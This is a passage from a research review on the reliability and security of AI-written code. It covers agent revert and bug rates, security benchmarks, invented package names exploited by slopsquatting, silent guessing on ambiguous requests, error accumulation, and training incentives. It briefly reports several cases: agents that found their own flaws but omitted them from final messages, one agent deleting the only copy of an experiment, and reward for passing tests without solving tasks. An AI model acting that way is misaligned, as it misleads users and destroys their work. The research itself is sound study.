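Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents had opened 33,596 of them, the same set that Ehsani and colleagues used, and humans had opened 4,027. For each merged change, Kraishan found the file it had altered most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for notes describing a revert, which is a change that undoes an earlier one.

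| Author | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Human | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |

Chance could explain the differences between humans and Claude Code, Cursor or Copilot, but not the low figure for Codex or the high one for Devin.

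The method has two weaknesses that matter for the comparison with human changes. Kraishan drew the human changes from 810 projects in which agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The Codex figure rests on 17,756 merged changes, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human changes in the sample. Those projects may revert changes less often. The search also goes by file, so it could wrongly attribute the removal of somebody else's work to another change in the same file. A file that changes often would then have a high revert rate regardless of who wrote the code. As Kraishan points out, the search also misses errors that someone quietly rewrote.

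Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs in 2,275 merged agent changes and 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. They searched the projects' later history for commits with words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix" in their messages. For each of these commits, they used a standard algorithm to find which earlier change last touched the repaired lines, and treated that change as the source of the bug.

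They divided the period in which each project had used agents into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of agent changes than of human changes had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was tiny. The share for agents also fell between the second and third parts, which they attributed to better models and more experienced users. Some of that fall may be because their data ends in November 2025, so people had less time to find bugs in the newer code.

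The word search is crude because "fix" also appears in notes about typing mistakes. Leith adds that the algorithm is known to attribute bugs to commits that only reformatted the code. These errors affect both groups and tend to obscure any difference between them.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead used static analysis on 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects. Each commit's record named one of five AI tools. The study ran the same checking programs on the code just before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it was absent before and was on a line the commit had changed.

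About 9.1% of the commits added at least one problem, ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely stop it working. Only 1,650 commits, or about one in 180, added a problem that the checkers classed as a correctness problem, and most of these problems were references to names that the program never defines. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but did not define the constant, and the script stayed broken for more than three weeks.

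The actual error rate is far higher than one in 180, because static analysis cannot detect mistakes such as a wrong refund rule or a list in the wrong order. The checkers also raise false alarms. Two of the researchers inspected 99 of the reported problems and found that about one in seven was not real.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its project and found 22.7% still there. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those over nine months old. If maintainers kept working through the backlog, the share should be much lower for older problems, so they seem to fix most problems early or not at all. The count of fixed problems includes any that disappeared because someone deleted the file.

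The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The security result may be less bad than it sounds, because new code brings new problems whoever writes it, and Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison. They left out human commits because programmers often use AI without recording it, so they could not assemble a reliably human sample.

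Kraishan compared agents' pull requests with human ones by searching the added lines for patterns that often signal a security flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agent changes and 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception. Its changes contained a pattern 9.5% of the time, but they were also several times longer than the others. A pattern search would miss the flaw in the refund page that shows strangers' orders. Laboratory tests that ask models for security-sensitive code find flaws far more often.

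### Why the results differ

None of these studies compared agents and people on the same work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined jobs. A low revert rate for Codex may therefore mean that Codex writes better code, or that people give it tasks that are hard to get wrong. A fairer design would follow the same projects before and after they adopt a tool. Liu and colleagues cite one such study, in which He and colleagues looked at 807 projects that had adopted Cursor and found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity.

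**Size.** Dividing by length can distort a comparison as much as it corrects it. To measure follow-up work, Kraishan also counted the later commits to each change's main file per 100 changed lines. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5, and humans had 5.3. But three later commits to a file give a score of 0.6 after a 495-line change and 5.8 after a 52-line change, so nearly the whole gap would appear even if Claude Code's and humans' changes needed the same number of follow-ups.

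Studies also disagree on whether agents' code needs more rework than human code. Popescu and colleagues, as summarised by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, studied about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code survived less often than human code and that people rewrote it more. Kraishan found no agent whose code needed more follow-up per line than human code did. The two studies cover different sets of agents and measure different things, since a single follow-up commit can rewrite one line or a hundred.

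The AI-assisted pull requests that CodeRabbit analyzed had an average of 10.83 issues each. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues studied had an average of 1.6, or only 0.1 without code smells and security problems. A pull request often contains several commits, but most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define an issue. A team worried about outages would want the smallest of these numbers, while a team that has to maintain the code for ten years might want the largest.

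The ranking of coding agents depends on the measure and on whether the comparison adjusts for project. Devin had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's data but the fewest problems per commit in Liu and colleagues' data. Claude Code had the third-highest merge rate of five agents in Ehsani and colleagues' data, at 59%. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' analysis, which adjusted for the project that each change went to, it came first, at 84%, though its lead over Codex could have been due to chance. An average over all agents mostly reflects the most common one, which in Kraishan's data was Codex, with about three quarters of the merged agent changes.

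Every comparison with human code here uses code changes from 2025. Agents at OpenAI doubled their unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, so even allowing for a change in the tasks, these comparisons describe weaker systems than the ones people use now. Repeating them with newer data will be hard because so much code attributed to humans is now partly written by AI. This mixing already narrows the measured difference between the two groups in the existing studies.

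### AI code against human code

In popular open-source projects in 2025, merged AI code does not seem to have caused more trouble than merged human code, whether measured by reverts or by traced bugs. Both methods start from the same public collection of agent pull requests, so they are not fully independent, and both probably favour the agents because of the tasks people gave them.

This finding reflects both the agents' work and the review it went through. Maintainers in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' projects merged about 85% of human pull requests and a smaller share of those from most of the agents, so they filtered the agents' work harder before anyone counted the bugs in it. Suppose agents and humans each submit 100 changes, and 25 of the agents' changes and 15 of the humans' are faulty. If reviewers catch 15 of the agents' faulty changes and five of the humans', 10 from each group get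 through. CodeRabbit's finding of more issues in AI pull requests is therefore compatible with Kraishan's finding of similar revert rates. METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests fits the same pattern.

At the same error rate, a team that merges more changes will have more errors. A team that merges 1,000 changes a year and reverts 11.5% of them has 115 reverts. If agents let it merge 2,000 at the same rate, it has 230. The rate will stay the same only if reviewers can examine twice as much code just as carefully, and Kraishan argues that reviewers' attention is already becoming the bottleneck.

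The shop owner has no reviewers, so errors that maintainers would have caught reach her customers, and the reassuring figures for merged code do not apply to her. None of these studies covers people in her position. They cover established open-source projects, an AI company's staff and one researcher who knew enough to question what Claude said.

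## Security flaws in generated code

Honest customers never see the flaw in the refund page, which shows a stranger's order to anyone who changes the number in the web address. An ordinary bug appears about as often as the situation that triggers it, so a rare one may never affect anyone. An attacker, however, looks for the rare input that triggers a security flaw and then repeats it. A flaw that honest customers would trigger once in a million visits can leak every order in the shop in an afternoon.

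*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily a careful agent can leave such a flaw. The model Kimi K3 had to write the part of a program that imports archives uploaded by users. The specification required the code to read each file in the archive as YAML, a common text format for structured data. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code and its own tests, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the import worked but failed all four security tests. The YAML reader it used will create any kind of object named in a file, which can let a malicious file run commands on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed every test. The specification did not mention the restriction, so tests of the requested behaviour could not reveal that it was missing.

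### Veracode's scanner results

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tested more than 100 models on short coding tasks. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 80 tasks in which the model completes a partly written program that can be finished securely or insecurely. Veracode's own scanner then inspects the result. On average the models wrote secure code 56% of the time, compared with 55% in the company's first report. The best of the 11 models added in summer 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

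The 56% is an average over every model Veracode has tested in four years, so adding 11 new ones could hardly change it. But the new models don't seem much better. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives 62% for each of the two runners-up, which puts the average of the 11 between 54% and 58%.

The results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, only 15% of the time. They avoided log injection, in which an attacker puts line breaks into a message to forge entries in the program's log, 12% of the time. A test with more SQL tasks would have produced a much higher average. The average also gives flaws equal weight regardless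 of severity, so forging a log entry counts as much as stealing a database.

Choosing a different kind of model helped little. Models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general models 52%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56% and the others 51%. The programming language mattered more, with 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

### Tests that attack the code

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They made three tasks from each vulnerability by removing only the vulnerable function, the whole file or much of the surrounding program. The agent gets a description of what the missing code must do, with no mention of security. One set of hidden tests checks that the program works, and another attacks it while it is running.

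Six leading agents of 2026 produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but only 16.4% to 25.1% of their programs both worked and withstood the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share, at 25.1%. Agents that took more steps on a task did not write more secure code.

The six agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of their attempts were secure. The defence there is a check inside the code they were writing, such as making sure that data fits into the space reserved for it. They did worst where the defence depends on a rule that the specification leaves out, such as which data a response may reveal (0.7%) or which other servers the program may contact (2.4%). For access control, which includes the refund page's flaw, 18.3% of attempts were secure. A model can routinely add a bounds check, but to protect the orders it has to consider who might open the page.

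These figures do not mean that three quarters of all generated code is open to attack, because every task is set at a point where a real programmer made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the hardest cases. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, which would not happen with a new program.

The rate of security flaws depends heavily on the tasks. On this benchmark, 64% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts worked but were open to attack. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model left such a flaw in 13% of attempts on CWEval, a set of 119 short functions in five languages. Both benchmarks run attacks on the code, and neither mentions security in the request.

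### Why scanners and attacks disagree

A scanner looks for patterns its makers know to be dangerous, so it misses insecure code that fits none of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%. The low rate of security warnings in agents' pull requests is therefore weak evidence that the code is secure. Veracode probably misses fewer flaws, because it designed each task around a known weakness.

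Security scanners also raise false alarms, and they do not check whether the program works. An empty function has no security flaws, so if a study measures only the share of programs that are secure, a model can score higher by writing code that does less.

A successful attack, by contrast, proves that the flaw exists. A failed attack shows only that the code resisted that attack, so the share of programs that pass an attack test is an upper limit on the share that are secure. The tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests they had planned to reuse read the program's text instead of running it, and a program could pass some of them by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests, then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't change how it runs, and confirmed that the code still failed the new tests.

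### Whether newer models are safer

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. Copilot then completed short pieces of code using a model that is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies on CWEval, covering three successive releases from each company, with 100 attempts per task. They tracked the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. Every company's newest release still had a gap, ranging from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

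The gap between working code and secure code can make progress look smaller than it is. Google's gap barely changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro because both shares rose by about the same amount. Yet the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. That is the figure that matters to someone who has just accepted a working program. Every company's newest flagship model produced a higher share of programs that were both working and secure than its first did.

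A single upgrade can still make generated code less secure. OpenAI's gap fell from about 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses. The newest flagship models from three companies replaced a plain text search with a more powerful kind that lets an attacker tie up the server with a carefully chosen search pattern.

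This improvement is hard to reconcile with Veracode's flat average. Veracode averages every model it has tested in four years, while Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each model with its predecessor. The tasks and grading also differ, and CWEval is old enough that newer models may have trained on it. Both studies find that almost every model fails on log injection, although the fix is only to remove line breaks from the input.

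The security of generated code can depend more on the software libraries it uses than on the model that wrote it. For example, a working program can verify a digital signature and still let an attacker choose a weaker method of verification. This flaw appeared in 73% of working Go programs but 4% of working Python programs, because the Python library won't run unless the programmer names the method. Among programs that read YAML, a data format, 80% of those in Python were vulnerable, mostly because they used an unsafe reader already present in the prompt. The JavaScript library for YAML is safe by default, and none of the JavaScript programs were vulnerable.

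### Flaws copied from existing code

Agents usually work in an existing project and read its code to see how things are done. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested what happens when that code has security flaws in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026).

The researchers prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair ask for the same missing piece of code, but similar code elsewhere in the project contains the necessary safety check in one version and lacks it in the other. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. For these tasks, the researchers checked only that the project still built and that a known attack failed, so some of the "secure" results may not have worked properly. That affects both versions and is unlikely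 to explain the large difference.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote 96 new web services in projects that already contained finished services they did not need. Compared with an empty project, flawed existing services lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, probably because an agent can write a separate service without reading the others. Existing services whose flaws could not occur in the new service made little difference.

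Telling the agent to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap in how often it wrote secure code between secure and insecure surroundings, to as much as 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ tasks. METR's maintainers rejected some AI changes for ignoring the project's conventions, but telling an agent to follow them also spreads the project's flaws. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code helped, as did a general instruction to follow good security practice, but a gap of 11 to 32 points remained with either one. With the security instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in secure surroundings and 68% of the time in insecure ones.

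When asked afterwards to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, but their final messages to the user rarely mentioned it. Sun and colleagues fear a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next. They studied only one step of this cycle, so it is unknown how fast flaws would accumulate in a project. Repairing known flaws before giving an agent new work in the same area is still a sensible precaution.

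### Asking for secure code

The easiest measure is to ask for secure code in the prompt. Wu and colleagues repeated their 450 tasks with four agents, adding a request to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. Al Mamun and Uddin (*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, 2026) tried a similar instruction in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Works, before | Works, after | Works and is secure, before | Works and is secure, after |
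|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | CWEval (48 tasks) | 94.2% | 88.8% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

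On the harder benchmark, the sentence added 15 to 21 points for three of the four agents, with almost no downside. Most of their programs were still insecure, and the agents still almost never worked out which data to withhold.

On CWEval, the instruction raised the share of Sonnet 5.5's sessions that produced secure code from 87.1% to 91.2%, but it lowered the share that produced working code by slightly more. The share that produced code both secure and working barely changed. One likely reason is that the model already wrote secure code for most of these tasks and had little room to improve. Another is that the two prompts differed in more than one sentence. The first asked the agent to verify that the code compiled and behaved as specified, while the second shifted the focus to security. The drop in working code was also small, at 13 of 240 sessions, and three difficult tasks could account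 for it.

When security measures break a program, they typically do so by rejecting valid input. One CWEval task is to store a value that a visitor's browser sends, such as a list of preferred languages. Given descriptions of relevant weaknesses, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that blocked the attack but also rejected any list with more than one language.

### Checking for likely weaknesses

Al Mamun and Uddin's own method, SecGent, is meant to avoid that trade-off. It searches the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, for those relevant to a request. Searching with the request alone placed the right weakness in the top five results for only 47.1% of tasks, because requests describe what a program should do, while the catalogue describes how programs fail. SecGent therefore has a model generate a hypothetical insecure version of the requested program and adds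 that to the search. Together with plainer catalogue entries and re-ranking of the results, this raised the figure to 89.1%.

A model then writes one test of normal behaviour and one attack based on the weaknesses found, before any code exists. The coding model gets the list of weaknesses but not the tests, so it can't write code just to pass them. If its program fails, the coding model sees the error messages and has two chances to repair the program. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass and breaks neither test.

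On the 48 tasks in the table, SecGent with Sonnet 5.5 produced programs that were both working and secure 93.3% of the time, against 87.9% for Claude Code with the security instruction, again a difference of 13 sessions out of 240. On all 119 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 reached 81.2% with a plain request, 89.4% with the list of weaknesses and 92.1% with the tests and repairs as well. About three quarters of the improvement came from the list, which told the model what could go wrong with each program.

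Incorrect tests can mislead the model. In one task the program had to list the contents of a folder, and the generated test wrongly expected the folder's own name to appear in the list. The original program was correct, but the repaired version added a made-up entry to satisfy the test. Across five models, the repairs turned 71 failing programs into working and secure ones and spoiled 11 that had been fine. CWEval suits SecGent unusually well because each CWEval task targets a weakness from the catalogue that SecGent searches. Nobody has yet tried the method on whole projects.

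Other methods divide the work among several copies of a model. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner, a security adviser, a coder and a reviewer. Each receives only the finished documents from earlier stages, because in a shared conversation the agent responsible for correctness tended to start commenting on security. On CWEval, the method raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 19.6 percentage points across six older models. GPT-4o's share rose from 50.4% to 70.6%, with almost no loss of working code. An earlier method that adds security guidelines to the prompt had cut GPT-4o's share of working programs from 80.7% to 33.6%.

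Sonnet 5.5 with a plain request does better on the same 119 tasks than GPT-4o with all four agents. Adding a second agent that reviewed the code for general quality, without a list of weaknesses, brought Sonnet 5.5 to 87.9%. Developers using a current model should therefore measure what a simple review adds before building anything more elaborate.

Mixing models from different companies helps, within limits. Of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested, the best solved 25.1% of the tasks securely. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six produced a secure solution, although a system would still have to recognise which one it was. All six failed on the other 56%, compared with about 24% if they had failed independently, as in von Neumann's proof.

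### Invented packages

Programmers usually install packages, pieces of finished software that anyone can publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many questions, note the names it invents, and publish malicious software under one of them. Anyone who then follows the same advice installs the malicious software. This attack is called slopsquatting, a name that dates from April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

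If generated code names a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the user or agent notices. The same code becomes dangerous once an attacker registers that name, because the installation then succeeds.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended and open models 21.7%, with 205,474 different invented names in total. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, though DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open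 model tested. The best result was no better than the best from 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These names account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages, so an attacker who registered the available ones could reach users of all five models. Defenders can also block these names, and PyPI already blocks some of them.

So far, attackers have registered few of the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of them to reserve the names. Churilov accidentally published his list of shared names during that time. He found no sign that this led to registrations, but with his sample he could have detected only a very large effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the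 registries removed it.

The models Churilov tested answered in a single response, without tools. A coding agent that tries to install a package finds out immediately if the name is unregistered, so its code should contain fewer invented package names. But the agent may install a malicious package before anyone has read the name. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

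Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them tiny, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Looking up relevant information before answering cut this to 11.5%. Checking only that a package exists is weak protection, because half of the names that small models invented in the tests for *Names Can Hurt* (2026) were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. A list of approved packages avoids this weakness, because an attacker who registers a name on PyPI still cannot add it to the list.

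## Why flawless output is hard to reach

Two limits on generated code are absolute. A model cannot know a preference that the user has not stated and that nothing else reveals, and no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is correct. More computing, testing or human attention would remove more of the other errors, but the builder has to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the effort.

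### Requests that fit many programs

The shop owner's request does not specify whether customers get the shipping fee back, how long they have to ask, or whether they can return half an order. The model has to decide each of these points, because the program must do something in every case. If there are six such decisions and the model has an independent 90% chance of choosing what the owner wanted on each, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. Many of the wrong programs would be good code for a shop with different policies.

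A model that knows more about shops will guess better, but only up to a point. If 70% of the owners who type those ten words want to keep the shipping fee, and nothing in the project shows which kind of owner this is, the model's best strategy is to keep the fee every time, which will be wrong for the other 30%. More training can't lower that error rate, but the system can lower it by asking the owner.

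*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, separates ambiguous requests, which have several valid readings, from underspecified ones, which lack information the task requires. An agent that lacks the password to the payment service will probably get stuck, and somebody will notice, but one that misreads "refund" as store credit will finish the page and report success.

Models often guess what an ambiguous instruction means without telling the user. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how well coding agents clarify such instructions, found that silent guessing was the most common failure when the model had a single turn. For instance, a model asked to "clean up" a table may delete every row with a missing value. Other models asked questions too vague to help, such as a request for more details, or made up a convenient condition, such as that the data was already sorted.

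Wrong guesses do more damage in a new project than in a small repair. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing requirement in a new project can affect the architecture, the dependencies and the interfaces that other programs rely on. Changing a refund deadline from 14 days to 30 takes a minute, but discovering that one order can have two payments may mean rebuilding the database. Even if agents ask questions, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that the answers would mainly help them finish tasks and would do much less to stop them from breaking constraints.

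### What checkers and tests cannot settle

Even with a complete specification, someone still has to check whether the program meets it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can answer this question correctly for every program. His theorem covers every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker of refund programs existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then calculates the refund correctly. The new program is correct exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

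Rice's theorem still allows a checker to answer "can't tell" and a person or machine to prove that a particular program is correct. A system could deliver only programs that come with such a proof, but it would then reject some correct programs because it couldn't prove them correct.

Tests can miss errors because they only sample the possible inputs. If a fault shows up on one input in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. It takes about 4,600 tests to bring that down to 1%. If a shop's refund code had such a fault and handled 10,000 requests a year, the fault would show up about ten times a year.

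Testing a program on every possible input is possible in principle if the range of inputs is limited, but it takes too long unless that range is very small. A program that takes two 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

Faults tend to cluster at boundaries, such as a refund on the last permitted day, so a tester who picks inputs deliberately finds many more faults than one who picks at random. But a tester who has never thought about gift cards won't test them. Each test also needs a right answer to compare with, so the tester again has to find out what the user wants.

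### How errors accumulate

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If an agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake and gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds $0.99^{100}$ of the time, again about 37%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built a model of this kind for METR's time-horizon data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the work would take a human. If $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, which Ord calls its half-life, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

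$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If an agent's half-life is 10 hours, meaning it succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, it succeeds on 90% of tasks that take about an hour and a half, 99% of those that take about nine minutes and 99.9% of those that take 52 seconds.

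Beyond 99%, each extra nine of reliability divides the length of task a model can complete by ten. Ord estimated that gaining an extra nine for tasks of the same length would take about two years, since the length models could handle was then doubling every seven months. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about one year.

Agents fix some of their own mistakes, but others show no visible sign until many steps later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on terminal tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had made at least one error and recovered. In the failed runs, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27, and no visible sign of it appeared until about step 16. In one failed run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, and the command failed without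 a message. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message came at step 23.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. They also compiled step-by-step labels for the runs on software engineering and terminal tasks. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so errors are far from independent. If those two rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. At that overall rate, 25% of 28-step runs would have no mistakes if errors were independent, but clustering raises that share to about 42%.

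Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends mainly on the feedback it gets from its environment. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but they still solved 72% of those tasks because failing tests and error messages showed them that something was wrong. On terminal tasks, where the feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, one agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, in a run that the benchmark scored as solved.

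Multiplying per-step success rates predicts overall success fairly well when one error makes every later step wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell by a constant factor per unit of task length in 28 of 36 model-task pairs. The decline was steepest on a cipher task, where one misapplied edit corrupts all the steps that follow. In the other pairs, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, after which their success rate collapsed.

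The averages in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) suggest that success declines more slowly with task length than independent steps would predict, although the paper reports the opposite. Across ten models, success was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where independent steps would predict roughly 34%. One model, Qwen3 30B, did decline faster than predicted, to 22.2% instead of 33.0%.

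Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A falling rate puts more of the failures at the start, which shortens the horizon at high reliability. With a 10-hour half-life and $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon shrinks from nine minutes to about 30 seconds. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", since the available data cannot distinguish between curves that differ by a factor of 20 at that level of reliability.

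The falling rate may not mean that the agent becomes more careful as it works. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. On average, 28% of its attempts fail in the first hour and only 7% of the remaining attempts fail in the eleventh, because by then nearly all of those left are on easy tasks.

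Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of small sums, each using the previous result, and the long version began with the same steps as the short one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at greater lengths. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

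Both models are small and the task involves no tools, so the size of the effect in real coding is unknown. Still, it suggests that cutting a long job into short pieces and checking each result may make each piece easier, in addition to catching errors early.

### What training rewards

A language model first learns by predicting text, including a great deal of public code. Some of that code is faulty, and a model that predicts it well reproduces the faults too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that this kind of training leads to errors even if every example is correct.

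The argument turns a model that writes answers into a classifier that judges them. Suppose a request has $V$ right answers and a much larger number, $E$, of plausible wrong ones. The classifier labels an answer "right" if the model would produce it with a probability above $1/E$, and "wrong" otherwise.

Each wrong answer that gets the label "right" takes up more than $1/E$ of the model's output, so the share of wrong answers mislabelled this way cannot exceed the model's generation error rate. The right answers that get the label "wrong" each have a probability of at most $1/E$, so together they take up at most $V/E$ of the output. Now test the labels on a mixture that is half right answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half wrong ones. If $c$ is the share mislabelled and $r$ is the generation error rate, then

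$$r \ge 2c - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is small if the model produces answers about as often as they occur in its training data. If the labels are wrong 5% of the time and there are 100 plausible wrong programs for every right one, the model writes wrong programs at least 9% of the time, minus $\delta$. Writing correct code is therefore at least as hard as recognising it.

The bound applies to a model that imitates its training data, so it does not make errors inevitable. A system can avoid it by declining to answer, asking a question or looking something up. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), makes a similar argument about facts that follow no pattern. The name of an option in a rarely used library is such a fact, and an agent can look it up in the library's documentation instead of guessing.

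Kalai and colleagues also blame benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. SWE-bench likewise scores an agent that stops to ask what the user meant no higher than one that breaks the project. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

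### Gaming the tests

In a later stage of training, developers give the model tasks with automatic tests and reinforce the programs that pass. This also reinforces programs that pass the tests without solving the problem.

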